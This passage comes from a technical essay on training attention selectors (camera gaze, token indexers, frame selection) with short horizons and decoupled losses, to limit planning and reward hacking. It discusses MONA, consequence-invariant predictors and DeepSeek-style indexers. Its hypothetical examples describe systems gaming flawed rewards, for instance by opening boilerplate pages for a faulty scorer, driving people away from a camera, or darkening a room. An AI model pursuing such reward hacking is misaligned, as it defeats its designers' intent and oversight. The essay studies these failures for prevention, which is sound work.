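where D is the average distance to the source and H is the entropy of its location in bits. If the source is equally likely to be in any of eight cells (3 bits) at an average distance of 5, the estimate is 5 + 4 − ½ = 8.5 steps. The rule actually minimises the expected logarithm of this quantity. In the cases that Loisy and Eloy could compare, it did almost as well as the learned policy.

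This is an attractive compromise for a designer who wants some foresight without an opaque planner. Anyone can read the formula and see that it rewards being close and being certain, whereas a network's value estimate could reward anything that preceded success in training, including effects on the scene or on people. But someone has to know enough about the problem to write the formula.

### One-step training with an overseer's foresight

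Shortening the horizon of the training reward restricts planning more fundamentally than shortening the search, because it removes the pressure to learn preparatory looks. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", claims only that this limits planning "caused by optimization".

Training on one-step rewards doesn't remove planning ability that comes from somewhere else. Many zooming models start from language models that may already be able to plan, and one-step rewards put little pressure on them to lose that ability unless it lowers those rewards.

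Purely one-step training also makes the selector worse at problems like XOR. *MONA* restores some foresight by adding a second reward. At each step, training maximises only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without waiting to see how things turn out, so later rewards never flow back to earlier choices.

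Suppose a selector takes two looks at a contract to help answer a question, and a faulty automatic scorer gives a full score of 1 whenever the system has read two particular pages of standard wording. If the first look goes to the table of contents, the system usually finds the right clause, and its final score averages 0.8. If the first look goes to one of the standard pages, the second can go to the other, and the final score is 1. Neither choice of first look adds to the score immediately.

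- *Ordinary training* credits the first look with the final score, so it learns to open the standard page.
- *One-step training* gives both looks 0 and has no preference.
- *MONA* adds the overseer's estimate. An overseer who sees the point of a table of contents might give it 0.7 and the standard page 0.1, so the selector learns to open the contents.

*MONA* addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score through a sequence of steps its designers didn't want, by training the system to look only one step ahead. The paper argues that this training doesn't favor opaque strategies, since they earn no additional reward or approval and probably have drawbacks.

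The method relies on the overseer for both safety and performance. In the XOR problem, an overseer who knows that X and Y belong together will approve of reading X first, and the selector will learn to do so. If the overseer doesn't know this, X will get no credit and the selector will settle for the hint. *MONA* therefore can't be expected to discover useful preparatory looks that its overseer doesn't recognise.

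Looking only one step ahead also does not prevent a component from exploiting a flawed reward or a mistaken overseer in a single look. The paper presents the method as a trade in which developers accept single-step hacking because it is easier to address.

The source of the approval matters too. If a designer replaced the human overseer with a network trained to predict the final task reward, that network would be a learned value estimate like Loisy and Eloy's. In the contract example, it would learn that opening the standard page leads to full marks and would give that action a high approval score.

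### When developers choose among short-sighted models

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes three conditions an incentive can meet. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour with enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. A myopic training algorithm can hide an incentive from the learner, but the incentive is still present.

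The title refers to cases in which a learner's outputs change its later inputs. For example, a recommender might drive away some of its users, which would raise its later scores if the remaining users were easier to predict. Training a recommender only on the next click does not reward this behavior, but the recommender could still develop it by chance.

Developers can then unintentionally reward that habit. Suppose they train 20 camera selectors with one-step rewards, run each for a month, and keep the one whose system made the fewest mistakes. Some of the cameras happen to turn abruptly when people approach, so people avoid the area and the emptier scene is easier to interpret. The month's mistake count reflects this effect, although no training reward did. If the 20 selectors' long-run scores vary at random around an average, the best will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above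 it.

Choosing once among 20 models applies weak selection pressure compared with millions of training updates, and it can only favour behaviours that at least one of the models already has. The pressure grows if developers copy the chosen model, vary it slightly and choose again many times, which is a form of training with a horizon of a month.

To keep the horizon short throughout, developers would also have to compare candidate selectors on their one-step scores. Testing them on stored recordings is a partial alternative, because a selector can't improve its score by changing a recorded scene. But if the test measures the final answer after many looks, it can still favour a selector whose early looks set up later ones.

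## Can attention be trained without any signal from the task reward?

The task can influence a selector through the reward and through developers' choices among trained candidates. *Decoupled training* gives the selector its own fixed objective, which is meant to keep the task from influencing it. Several large language models already contain a selector trained roughly this way, and their developers report little or no loss of quality. But the task still influences these selectors indirectly, because they learn by imitating a model that the task has shaped.

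### What consequence-invariance demands

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a strict account of what a training process has to leave out. It concerns a predictor, a network that takes a question about the world and returns a probability. The designer starts with a prior P₀ over possible causal models of the world and a fixed dataset Dₙ. Training aims at the posterior

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ),

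and the loss is zero only when the predictor's answers equal the posterior's. Training is *consequence-invariant* if nothing in the loss, the update rule or the choice among saved versions favours a predictor because of what its deployed answers would bring about. The ban covers actual, predicted and desired effects.

Suppose a predictor publishes a high probability that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the developer then updates the predictor for being right, the update rewards it for making its forecast come true. Consequence-invariance forbids both this update and keeping whichever saved version made the most accurate published forecasts. The developer may still include the failure as an ordinary observation in a larger dataset for a later training run.

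The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers. For these forecasts, the design treats a published answer as an intervention, as if someone had set it from outside, and blocks any learning signal from the answer's effects back to the predictor.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper limits the probability of this with the bound

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

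R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because the harms it considers would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, which few predictors would make by chance. It argues that C is small because training has no signal pointing toward those predictors. The paper supports both claims with arguments rather than measurements, and the second holds only if accidental correlations between danger and what training rewards stay weak.

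### From a predictor to a selector

The ban on consequence signals applies to a selector almost unchanged. A designer can compute the selector's loss from fixed recordings, update the selector on that loss alone, and use the same loss to choose among saved versions.

The target is harder to transfer because a question about the world has one correct posterior probability, given a prior and a dataset, but no fact determines where a camera should look next. The designer has to choose a standard, such as another network's attention or the error in reconstructing a scene, and that standard may favour some outcomes. For example, a selector that imitates security guards who mostly watched young men will also mostly watch young men, even without a reward for doing so. *Safety from Honesty* has a similar problem with its prior and data, and assumes that nobody has engineered them to steer what happens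 after deployment.

A selector can also influence its own training data. If it learns while steering a camera, the camera records only the views the selector picks, so the dataset isn't fixed. Stored text and panoramas avoid this because software can compute the result of every possible look.

The predictor also keeps no record of earlier queries, which makes it harder to carry out a strategy across many of them. Most adaptive selectors, by contrast, need to remember earlier looks.

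However, training the selector on its own objective removes the incentive for the punctuation codes described earlier, because that objective does not reward passing the answer to a classifier.

A designer could stay closest to the original proposal by splitting the selector into a predictor and a short written rule. The predictor, trained on fixed data, would estimate what each possible look would show, and the rule would choose among the looks. *Safety from Honesty* similarly puts any agency the system needs into explicit code around the predictor, and it acknowledges that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor isn't. As with space-aware infotaxis, anyone could read the rule and see how far ahead it looks.

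### How DeepSeek trains its indexer

The largest practical examples of decoupled selectors are in language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An *indexer*, a small component inside each attention layer, scores the earlier tokens and decides which of them the main attention will read. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the score is

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · max(0, qⱼ(t) · k(s)).

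Each j is one of the indexer's heads. The vector qⱼ(t) represents the features that head selects for, k(s) represents the features of the earlier token, and their product measures how well the two match. Negative matches count as zero, and the weight wⱼ(t) determines how much each head contributes. If two heads have weights of 0.5 and 2 and matches of 4 and −3, the score is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 2.

The main attention uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or one in 64 when the context is 128K tokens (131,072).

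DeepSeek started from a model with dense attention and trained the indexer in two stages:

1. *Warm-up.* The developers froze everything except the indexer and kept dense attention switched on. For each token, they added up the attention weights from all the main heads and rescaled them to sum to 1. The indexer spent 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, learning to match this distribution.
2. *Sparse training.* They switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the indexer and the main model for another 15,000 steps, or 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned only from the language-modelling loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The indexer learned only from its mismatch with the main attention, calculated over the selected tokens.

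In both stages, the mismatch is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) log₂ [p(s) / q(s)],

where p is the main model's attention and q is the indexer's scores, converted into positive numbers that sum to 1. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, which here is bits.) If the main attention gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the indexer gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.12 bits. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

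The indexer's loss therefore has a horizon of one step. It compares the indexer's scores for a token with the main attention for that same token, and doesn't reward a selection for what it makes possible later. It also doesn't depend directly on whether the model predicts the next word correctly.

In the second stage, if the indexer leaves out an important token, the main attention never calculates a weight for it, so the loss cannot reflect the omission. The warm-up reduces this problem because dense attention covers every token.

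DeepSeek found no substantial drop in performance compared with the earlier dense model on short or long texts. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, an experimental release with the same architecture scored four points higher than the dense model. These results show that a strong language model can work with a selector that gets no direct signal from the task, although tests of whole models can't show that the indexer makes the best possible selections.

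### The same separation with blocks of text

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss to select blocks instead of single tokens. The selector scores each earlier token and gives each block of 128 tokens the score of its highest-scoring token. It then picks 16 blocks, which again makes 2,048 tokens. The block containing the current token is always one of the 16, so the selection always includes the immediate surroundings.

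The comparison covered three models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens in total. One used dense attention throughout. Another used sparse attention after a warm-up of 40 billion tokens. The third was a dense model converted to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The table shows some of the scores.

| Test | Dense | Sparse from near the start | Converted to sparse |
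|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER at 32K (finding facts in long texts) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The model that was sparse from near the start did about as well as the dense one. The converted model lost roughly three points in mathematics and programming, but it matched the dense model on RULER at 128K after further training on long texts. There was only one model of each kind, so small differences may be due to chance.

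Training the two parts together for so long also creates a feedback loop. The main model learns to use the blocks it receives, and its attention to those blocks becomes the selector's next target. An early pattern in the selector's choices could persist because the main model adapts to it. The loss neither rewards the selector for causing this nor prevents it.

### What actually keeps the task out

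Both designs use a *stop-gradient*, which tells the training software to treat a quantity as a constant, so that no learning signal passes back through it. This mostly protects the main model from the selector, rather than shielding the selector from the task. *LongCat Sparse Attention*, which builds on DeepSeek's method, explains that detaching the indexer's input keeps the indexer's gradients from disturbing the base model.

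Lai and colleagues also apply a stop-gradient to the main attention, which the selector imitates. Otherwise, training could reduce the mismatch between the two by making the main attention easier to imitate.

The task's gradient fails to reach the selector for a different reason, which is that the selector either keeps a token or drops it. A tiny change in one token's score almost never changes which tokens are in the top 2,048, so the language-modelling loss provides no information about how to adjust the scores. Lai and colleagues say they use a separate loss for this reason. The separation solves an engineering problem, so a developer who found a smoother way to select tokens might remove it without thinking about safety.

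*Dynamic Sparse Attention* (Levy, 2026) uses an intermediate arrangement. Levy trained indexers inside frozen Llama 3 models and passed their scores through a sigmoid, a smooth function that runs from 0 to 1. One part of the loss compared attention weights, as DeepSeek's does, but the main part compared the sparse model's final output with the dense model's. The training signal for an indexer in the first layer therefore reflects how its selections affect every layer above it. The target is still an existing model's output rather than a reward for correct answers, so the task influences these indexers less than it influenced the selectors trained on task reward.

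### How the task returns through the teacher

Even when no task gradient reaches an indexer, the task can influence it indirectly:

task loss or reward → main model → main attention → indexer's target → indexer

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions about long reports, and a flawed scorer gives higher marks to answers based on the executive summary. The main model's attention to the summary rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The KL loss then trains the indexer to score the summary's tokens higher, and the indexer starts leaving out the appendix that contradicts the summary. The flawed reward has therefore changed what the indexer selects, even though the indexer never received a reward itself.

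An indexer trained to imitate the main attention may also pick up its foresight. In a transformer, later tokens read information that the network stored at earlier ones. An error in predicting a later word can therefore adjust the attention at an earlier position, which can learn to collect information that later positions will use. In the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, one attention head carried information back from a future move. An indexer that imitated this head would learn to select the squares that the look-ahead uses. It wouldn't have to predict any moves, but the squares it selected would matter because of moves several steps ahead.

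DeepSeek continued training its model with reinforcement learning, including rewards for the outcome of reasoning and agent tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says this phase used sparse attention in the same way as the earlier sparse training. This implies, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly, that the indexer kept imitating the main attention while rewards were changing the main attention.

Reward can influence the indexer in fewer ways through the indirect route than through direct training. The indexer is trained only to match the main attention, so it can't learn on its own to select tokens that raise the reward. The main attention has to develop that preference first. Once it has, the indexer makes the preference harder to undo, because the main attention no longer has access to the tokens that the indexer leaves out.

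### Freezing the indexer, or the model it imitates

*GLM-5*, which uses DeepSeek's method, blocks this route by freezing the indexer's parameters during reinforcement learning. The paper says this speeds up training and avoids unstable learning in the indexer, and does not mention safety. Reinforcement learning was sensitive to how the system selected tokens. Some versions of the selection software could return slightly different results on repeated runs, which made the model's performance collapse within a few steps. The developers switched to a slightly slower version that always returns the same result.

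A frozen indexer's selections can still change during reinforcement learning, because it computes its scores from the main model's activations, which training continues to alter. The main model's update contains no term for how changes in those activations would affect the selection, so any shift in selection is a side effect of other learning, and training does not directly push it toward higher reward.

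Wang, Razanajato and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dense Attention is Necessary?*, freeze the main model instead. Their indexer learns from the dense attention of a finished Qwen3.5 model, so it can't influence its own target. On validation tasks with 16K and 32K tokens, two models with these indexers scored on average 2.04 and 1.13 points higher than with dense attention. They interpret this as preserving quality, not improving it. They warn that the tokens that receive the most attention may not be the best ones for the task. Because they average attention over all the heads, the indexer may miss a token that only one head needs.

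Each arrangement leaves the task a different way in.

| Arrangement | What the indexer imitates | How the task can still influence it |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Attention of a model that is still learning | Language-modelling loss, and apparently later rewards, through the main attention |
| *GLM-5* | The same, until reinforcement learning begins | Language-modelling loss through the main attention; rewards only through the indexer's inputs |
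| Wang and colleagues | Attention of a frozen model | Whatever shaped the model before the freeze |
| Levy | Attention and final output of a frozen model | The same, plus credit for effects on the final output |

Freezing the main model can reduce performance. When GLM-5's developers trained only the indexer on a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the RULER score at 128K fell from 79.21 to 71.35, with smaller losses on shorter texts. After they trained the indexer and main model together on 150 billion tokens, the score was only 0.35 points below the original.

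GLM-5's order of training is therefore a reasonable compromise. The main model adapts to the indexer while learning to predict text, and the indexer stops learning before training on rewards begins. There is less evidence about the block selector, because Lai and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### How much does the task signal help a selector?

Withholding the task's gradient would hurt performance if selectors learned much better with it. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, tested whether they do, using a language model with 31 million parameters. Small *gates*, with about 393,000 parameters in total, scored every pair of tokens and strengthened or weakened the attention between them. The test measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. With dense attention, the model's perplexity was 37.32, which means it was as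 uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about 37 equally likely tokens.

| What was learning | Learned gates | Random gates |
|---|---|---|
| Model and gates together | 48.73 | 49.83 |
| Gates only, with the model frozen | 37.29 | 46.86 |

When the gates and the main model trained together for 50,000 steps, learned gates were only 2.2% better than random ones. Aquino-Michaels calls this *routing absorption*. The main model has about 80 times as many parameters as the gates and adapts to whatever pattern they impose, so the quality of the pattern matters less. With the model frozen, the gates had a stable target and made almost all their progress in 500 steps.

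A similar pattern appeared in Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model with 28 attention layers. With every layer frozen, perplexity was 10.71 with learned gates and 42.26 with random gates. When eight layers could adapt, it was 10.48 with learned gates and 17.40 with random gates. Adaptation made little difference with learned gates, but it let the model compensate for much of the harm from random ones.

The frozen result of 37.29 came from gates that did not discard any tokens, which makes it less impressive. Even an ideal choice of 64 tokens out of 512 gives this model a perplexity of 46.00. When Aquino-Michaels used gates trained on the frozen model to keep only 64 tokens, the perplexity was 48.83, about the same as with joint training. With 256 tokens it was 37.57. Freezing made the gates much faster to train, but the small model's perplexity still rose when it ignored most of its input.

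The evidence is also limited because it comes from a single author, the full comparison covers only the small model, and longer joint training might give a different result. The jointly trained gates also learned from the language-modelling loss, whereas DeepSeek's indexer has its own loss and a warm-up. In LongCat's experiments, which used much larger models, replacing all learned selection with fixed rules clearly increased the training loss, so large models don't compensate for every difference between selectors.

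Still, a designer may lose very little by withholding the task's gradient from a small gate. The timing of that choice matters more. Aquino-Michaels trained new gates to imitate the attention of two finished models, one trained with dense attention and one trained jointly with gates. Both sets identified the most important tokens well, with agreement scores of 0.842 and 0.804 out of 1. But when the new gates took over the selection, perplexity was 48.6 in the dense model and 601.6 in the jointly trained one. If a developer trains a selector jointly and later replaces it with a decoupled one, the main model may no longer work properly.

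### Gaze trained to reconstruct what it hasn't seen

A moving camera has no dense attention to imitate, because it can't look at the whole room at once. It can learn instead from how well its looks allow a network to fill in the rest. Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman (2019) take this approach in *Emergence of Exploratory Look-Around Behaviors through Active Observation Completion*. Their system works as follows:

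1. It receives one narrow view of a scene, taken from a stored panorama.
2. A recurrent network adds the view to its memory, and a policy chooses where to turn next.
3. After a few glimpses, a decoder predicts what the full panorama looks like, including the parts the camera never faced.
4. The reward is higher when the prediction is closer to the real panorama, pixel by pixel.

Nobody has to label the images or specify a task. The same gaze policy was also useful for other perception tasks, such as recognising what kind of scene the camera was in, probably because views that reveal the layout of a room often reveal what the room is for.

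Reconstruction can be a poor training signal for attention when the task depends on something small. A blank wall may fill 10,000 pixels and a price tag 50, so predicting the wall's colour affects the reconstruction reward far more than predicting the tag. A selector that needs to read price tags would have to learn about them some other way.

The reward also doesn't remove planning. Let eₜ be the reconstruction error after look t, and let the reward for each look be the amount by which it reduces the error, eₜ₋₁ − eₜ. If training credits look t with its own reward and all the later ones, up to the last look T, the intermediate errors cancel and the total is

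(eₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + (eₜ − eₜ₊₁) + … + (e_T₋₁ − e_T) = eₜ₋₁ − e_T.

The look therefore gets credit for the final result, just as RAM's glimpses do, although the reward has nothing to do with a task. Suppose a camera can turn only one step at a time and the error starts at 10:

| First turn | Error after one look | Error after two looks | Reward for first look alone | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
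| Left, toward a patterned wall | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Right, toward a plain door frame | 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Turning right reveals little at first but lets the camera see a large hall on the next look. A selector trained on the total reward learns to turn right because doing so makes that later view possible.

Stored panoramas satisfy part of the consequence-invariance requirement, because nothing the policy does in training can change a real room. But the reward still depends on what follows from the policy's choices. Under a strict reading of the requirement, later looks also count as consequences, so training on their total reward would violate it.

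The difference matters more if a robot learns in real rooms. If the reward depends on how the room looks at the end, the robot could switch off the lights, because a dark room is easy to reconstruct. Scoring the reconstruction against the room's starting state fixes this, as it does for the blind sweep of the grid.

Other designs still use reconstruction but don't credit a glimpse for what later glimpses reveal. In *Active Visual Exploration Based on Attention-Map Entropy* (2023), Pardyl and colleagues train a network to reconstruct images from a few glimpses, then choose each new glimpse where the network's attention is most uncertain, so no separate gaze policy learns from rewards. Hassler and colleagues' glimpse system, described earlier, learns a policy but credits each choice only with the drop in error that immediately follows. Either rule could miss the hall behind the door frame unless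 that direction also looked promising at the first step.

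## Which options stay competitive when compute is tight?

A camera whose selector isn't allowed to plan where to look may miss the hall behind a door frame. It can make up for this with extra looks, but not when compute is tight, which gives its developer a reason to let the selector plan. The strength of that reason depends on how much compute an unrestricted selector saves, and one well-known argument implies that it can never do worse than a restricted one.

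### Why an agent should never do worse than a tool

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen gives what he calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. The agent can match the tool by taking no action except reporting its answer, and it can do better where acting helps. The same reasoning applies to selectors. An adaptive selector can ignore its observations and follow a fixed scan, and a selector with a long horizon can make the same choices as a one-step selector. Each restriction can therefore lower the best achievable performance but cannot raise it.

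Branwen adds that choosing what to compute on saves resources, because some data are worth more computation than others. For example, a trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed-size trial needs. Another of his examples suggests that the choice can be very simple. If each customer compares two queues and joins the better one, the worst delays are much shorter than if customers join queues at random, but comparing three or more queues adds relatively little.

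The proof concerns the best possible agent. Branwen says that to match it, a trained agent needs enough data to learn where acting doesn't help and a horizon long enough for exploration to improve its results. Training doesn't always achieve this. Without its bonus, DeepEyes stopped zooming and got worse on HR-Bench, and the MRI policies trained on all later rewards did slightly worse than the greedy ones.

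The proof also assumes that choosing which tokens to attend to takes no compute. In *AttentionIndex*, Park and Hwu (2026) timed two language models with indexers like DeepSeek's. For a prompt of one million tokens, scoring and selecting tokens took 53% of the time for the first pass in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% in GLM-5.3, which was 2.4 and 5.2 times as long as attention to the selected tokens.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak has a different objection. He accepts that people will build useful agents, but he expects agents and tools to specialise. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a large model to predict static data. On this view, most of the computation goes into a non-agentic predictor, and a light adapter turns it into something like a chatbot. He puts the predictor's share for GPT-3.5 at 99.9%.

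That share is probably lower in current models, which go through more reinforcement learning, but his description still fits the indexers in the previous section, which learned to select by imitating models that had mostly learned to predict text. His description is less reassuring about safety, because a component that uses little computation can still control which information reaches the rest of the system.

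### How much a choice may cost

Suppose a look costs c and choosing it costs d. An adaptive search that takes nₐ looks is cheaper than a fixed scan of n_f looks if

nₐ(c + d) < n_f c, or equivalently d/c < n_f/nₐ − 1.

In the 64-cell grid, the adaptive search takes at most 14 looks and the fixed scan at most 63. In the worst case, the adaptive search therefore uses no more compute than the scan if each choice takes at most 63/14 − 1 = 3.5 times as much compute as a look. For average compute, when both methods stop as soon as they know the answer, the limit is 32.5/8.75 − 1 ≈ 2.7 times. If a look can cover any set of cells, both methods need six looks and the limit is zero, so adaptive choices can't reduce worst-case compute.

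A trained selector also has to save enough compute to make up for its training. If a look and a choice each take one unit of compute, the adaptive search takes at most 28 units, 35 fewer than the fixed scan. A selector whose training took as much compute as 3.5 million looks would then need 100,000 searches to save that much.

An indexer pays for its choices differently, because it scores all N tokens before the model reads the best k. It saves computation if

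Nd + kc < Nc, or equivalently d/c < 1 − k/N.

If the model reads 2,048 tokens out of a million, selecting them saves compute as long as scoring a token takes less than 99.8% of the compute needed to read it. An indexer can therefore take up most of the remaining time and still use much less compute than dense attention.

The adaptive search's entire saving in these calculations comes from assuming that examining a block of eight cells takes the same compute as examining one cell. If a block takes eight times as much, the adaptive search in the grid takes up to 7 × 8 + 7 = 63 times the compute of examining one cell. That is the same maximum as the fixed scan, even if choosing where to look takes no compute. On average, the adaptive search takes 39.4 times the compute of examining one cell, compared with 32.5 for the fixed scan.

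Coarse first passes use little compute but are often unreliable. HiSA represents each block of neighbouring tokens by an average, picks the best blocks, and scores individual tokens only within those. Park and Hwu tested it on GLM-5.3 with the number of candidate tokens fixed at about 8,000. It recovered 83.9% of the tokens that a full search would select from a text of 16,000 tokens, but only 41.8% from one of 256,000. Averaging a block can hide the few important tokens in it. Grouping tokens by similarity instead of position raised recovery by 17 percentage points at one million tokens, at nearly the same speed.

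### Glimpses against whole images

*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveNN, a vision system close to the unrestricted design. It begins with a quick view of the whole image. After each glimpse, it decides whether it has seen enough and, if not, where to look next. A large network then processes only the chosen region. The system learns to make these decisions from its error on the task, using reinforcement learning, without labels showing where to look.

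A conventional model's computation grows with the number of pixels, while AdaptiveNN's depends on the number and size of its glimpses. On seven standard benchmarks, AdaptiveNN needed 4 to 8 times less computation than models that process the whole image, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 4 to 6 times in a language model that controls a robot, and reached 28 times for recognising signs in photographs taken from moving vehicles. The break-even rule predicts this pattern, because a sign fills a small part of a street scene and an exhaustive scan uses most of its computation on the rest.

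For developers who use large images on small devices, a saving of this size is a strong reason to choose an adaptive selector. The saving doesn't show that the selector needs task reward or a long horizon, because it was measured against exhaustive processing. Hassler and colleagues' one-step glimpse policy also avoids processing every region in full detail. A direct test would give both kinds of selector the same network and number of glimpses.

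AdaptiveNN can also adjust to a changing compute budget without retraining, by taking more or fewer glimpses. That is useful on a robot with a draining battery, but a one-step selector or a fixed list of looks can do the same if the designer stops it early.

### Choosing frames from a video

Researchers can match budgets more exactly for video, because they decide how many frames reach the model. The fixed scan here is uniform sampling, which takes frames at equal intervals. *RIDGE* (2026) notes that this covers the whole video coarsely and needs no scoring model.

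Choosing frames for their relevance to the question usually works better than sampling them uniformly. *MarKey* (2026) describes a greedy method that beat uniform sampling with 16, 32, 64 and 128 frames. At 128 frames, it scored 3.81 percentage points higher with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.20 points higher with Qwen3-VL-8B. *QCA* (2026) describes a method that also uses measures of how much the content changes and how varied the chosen frames are, and reports strong results even with substantially fewer frames than competing methods.

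Frame selection tends to have the largest advantage over uniform sampling when frames are scarce. In *Wavelet-based Frame Selection by Detecting Semantic Boundary for Long Video Understanding* (2026), the gains were particularly large with 8 and 16 frames. In *KFS-Bench* (2025), the advantage of several selection methods tended to shrink when the budget rose from 32 to 64 frames. *KFS-Bench* also tested a method that ignores the question and picks frames from clusters of similar ones. This method generally beat uniform sampling, by up to 1.3% on one benchmark and 2.6% on another, so some of the benefit comes from avoiding near-duplicates.

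Comparing methods at equal frame counts, however, leaves out the computation used to choose the frames. An hour of video sampled once a second gives 3,600 candidates. If scoring each one takes 2% as much computation as passing it to the main model, scoring them all takes as much as processing 72 frames. A method that selects 32 frames should then be compared with uniform sampling of 104. In the wavelet method, matching frames with text took 79% of the preprocessing time. Sampling fewer candidates from longer videos cut this step from 19.4 to 5.8 seconds with about the same accuracy.

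Greedy choice from a stored video is one of the safer forms of adaptive selection, so *MarKey*'s results are encouraging for a designer who wants to keep the horizon short. *RIDGE* lists one of the more elaborate rivals, which treats dividing the frame budget among parts of the video as a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical framework for choices with later consequences. Its actions are still only choices among recorded frames, but it shows how a tight budget can lead designers towards multi-step methods.

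### Zooming only during training

A model that zooms while it reasons has to process a new crop at each step, which makes it slow. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, move the zooming into training:

1. Software finds objects in an image and crops regions that cover only a small part of it, such as less than 10%.
2. Large "teacher" models write questions that the crop alone can answer. Several answers have to agree before a question enters the training set.
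3. The software returns to the full image, draws a box around the region and adds a note about it to the question.
4. A smaller "student" model learns by reinforcement learning to answer from this full image.

At run time, the student gets the image without a box and answers after a single look. Models trained this way on 74,000 examples scored higher than many zooming systems, including DeepEyes, and avoided the delay of repeated crops. So, at least on these tests, distillation can preserve much of the benefit of zooming without a policy that chooses crops at run time.

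The training also gives the student little opportunity to learn a zooming strategy. Object-finding software chose the crops, so the student had no sequence of glimpses to imitate, and training could not reward an early look for leading to a useful later one. But the student's internal attention still learns to concentrate on small regions, and its reward still comes from the final answer. A model with billions of parameters could also plan inside its reasoning.

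*Thinking Without Images* (2026) removes less of the policy. Its student learns to write down which part of the image it would inspect and what it would see there, while a teacher with access to the real crops and the answer evaluates each attempt. At run time the student receives only the original image but still imagines a series of inspections. These return no new observations, so they aren't looks in the sense used here, but they could carry a plan from one step to the next.

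Neither method can recover detail that the image encoder has discarded. If software shrinks an 8,000-pixel-wide photograph to 2,000 pixels, a letter 12 pixels tall becomes 3 pixels tall, and training cannot make it reliably legible. A full-resolution crop supplies the missing detail. Covering the whole image with full-resolution tiles would too, but it takes more compute. Distillation is therefore most promising when the encoder preserves the relevant detail but the model often fails to use it.

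### Reusing a selection of tokens

Language models offer the closest comparison between fixed and adaptive schedules. DeepSeek's indexer runs in every layer, but neighbouring layers select many of the same tokens. IndexCache therefore runs the indexer in only some layers and reuses the latest selection in the others. The schedule is fixed, but each indexer that runs still selects tokens by content.

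*Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with up to 31 of every 32 indexers switched off. The table shows percentage changes relative to the original models. Speed is how fast the model generates text for one user at the longest context tested. LongBench v2, like RULER, is a test on long texts. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Layers that run the indexer | DeepSeek-V3.2 speed | RULER | LongBench v2 | GLM-5 speed | RULER | LongBench v2 |
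|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | +13.7 | −2.7* | +0.8 | +10.6 | +2.9* | +1.3 |
| 1 in 4 | +22.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 | +17.7 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| 1 in 8 | +28.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 | +21.3 | +1.6* | +0.8 |
| 1 in 16 | +30.2 | −1.4 | −5.6* | +23.4 | −61.3* | −20.8* |
| 1 in 32 | +31.4 | −8.6* | −29.8* | +24.4 | −47.5* | −29.6* |

Clear losses begin when only 1 in 16 layers runs the indexer. The small drop on RULER at 1 in 2 is probably due to chance, because DeepSeek-V3.2 shows no reliable loss at 1 in 4 or 1 in 8, and GLM-5 improves. There is also little reason to run the indexer in fewer than 1 in 8 layers, since that ratio already provides most of the available speedup.

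Dilbaz and colleagues' own method has each layer use the previous indexer's selection, so the layer's own indexer can run at the same time as its attention. Combined with IndexCache at 1 in 8, it raises the speed gains to 33.7% and 25.0%, again without a reliable loss on these tests. Retraining only the indexers also makes sparser schedules more usable, and at 1 in 16 it reduced GLM-5's loss on RULER from 61.3% to 7.4%.

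A fixed schedule did worse on agent tasks with a small model. In *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) added indexers to Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. The model solved 31.6% of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with every indexer running and 27.0% with half of them running. The larger models in the previous table had built-in indexers and weren't tested on long sequences of actions, which may explain why they tolerated more reuse.

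Their alternative, Adaptive Index Reuse (AIR), varies the number of indexers it runs during a task. A small network takes signals such as the type of the latest tool output and picks one of five patterns, which use between 3 and 36 indexers. Its training reward is success on the whole task minus a penalty for computation. AIR therefore has a long horizon and a task reward, but it has only five possible actions and can't choose individual tokens.

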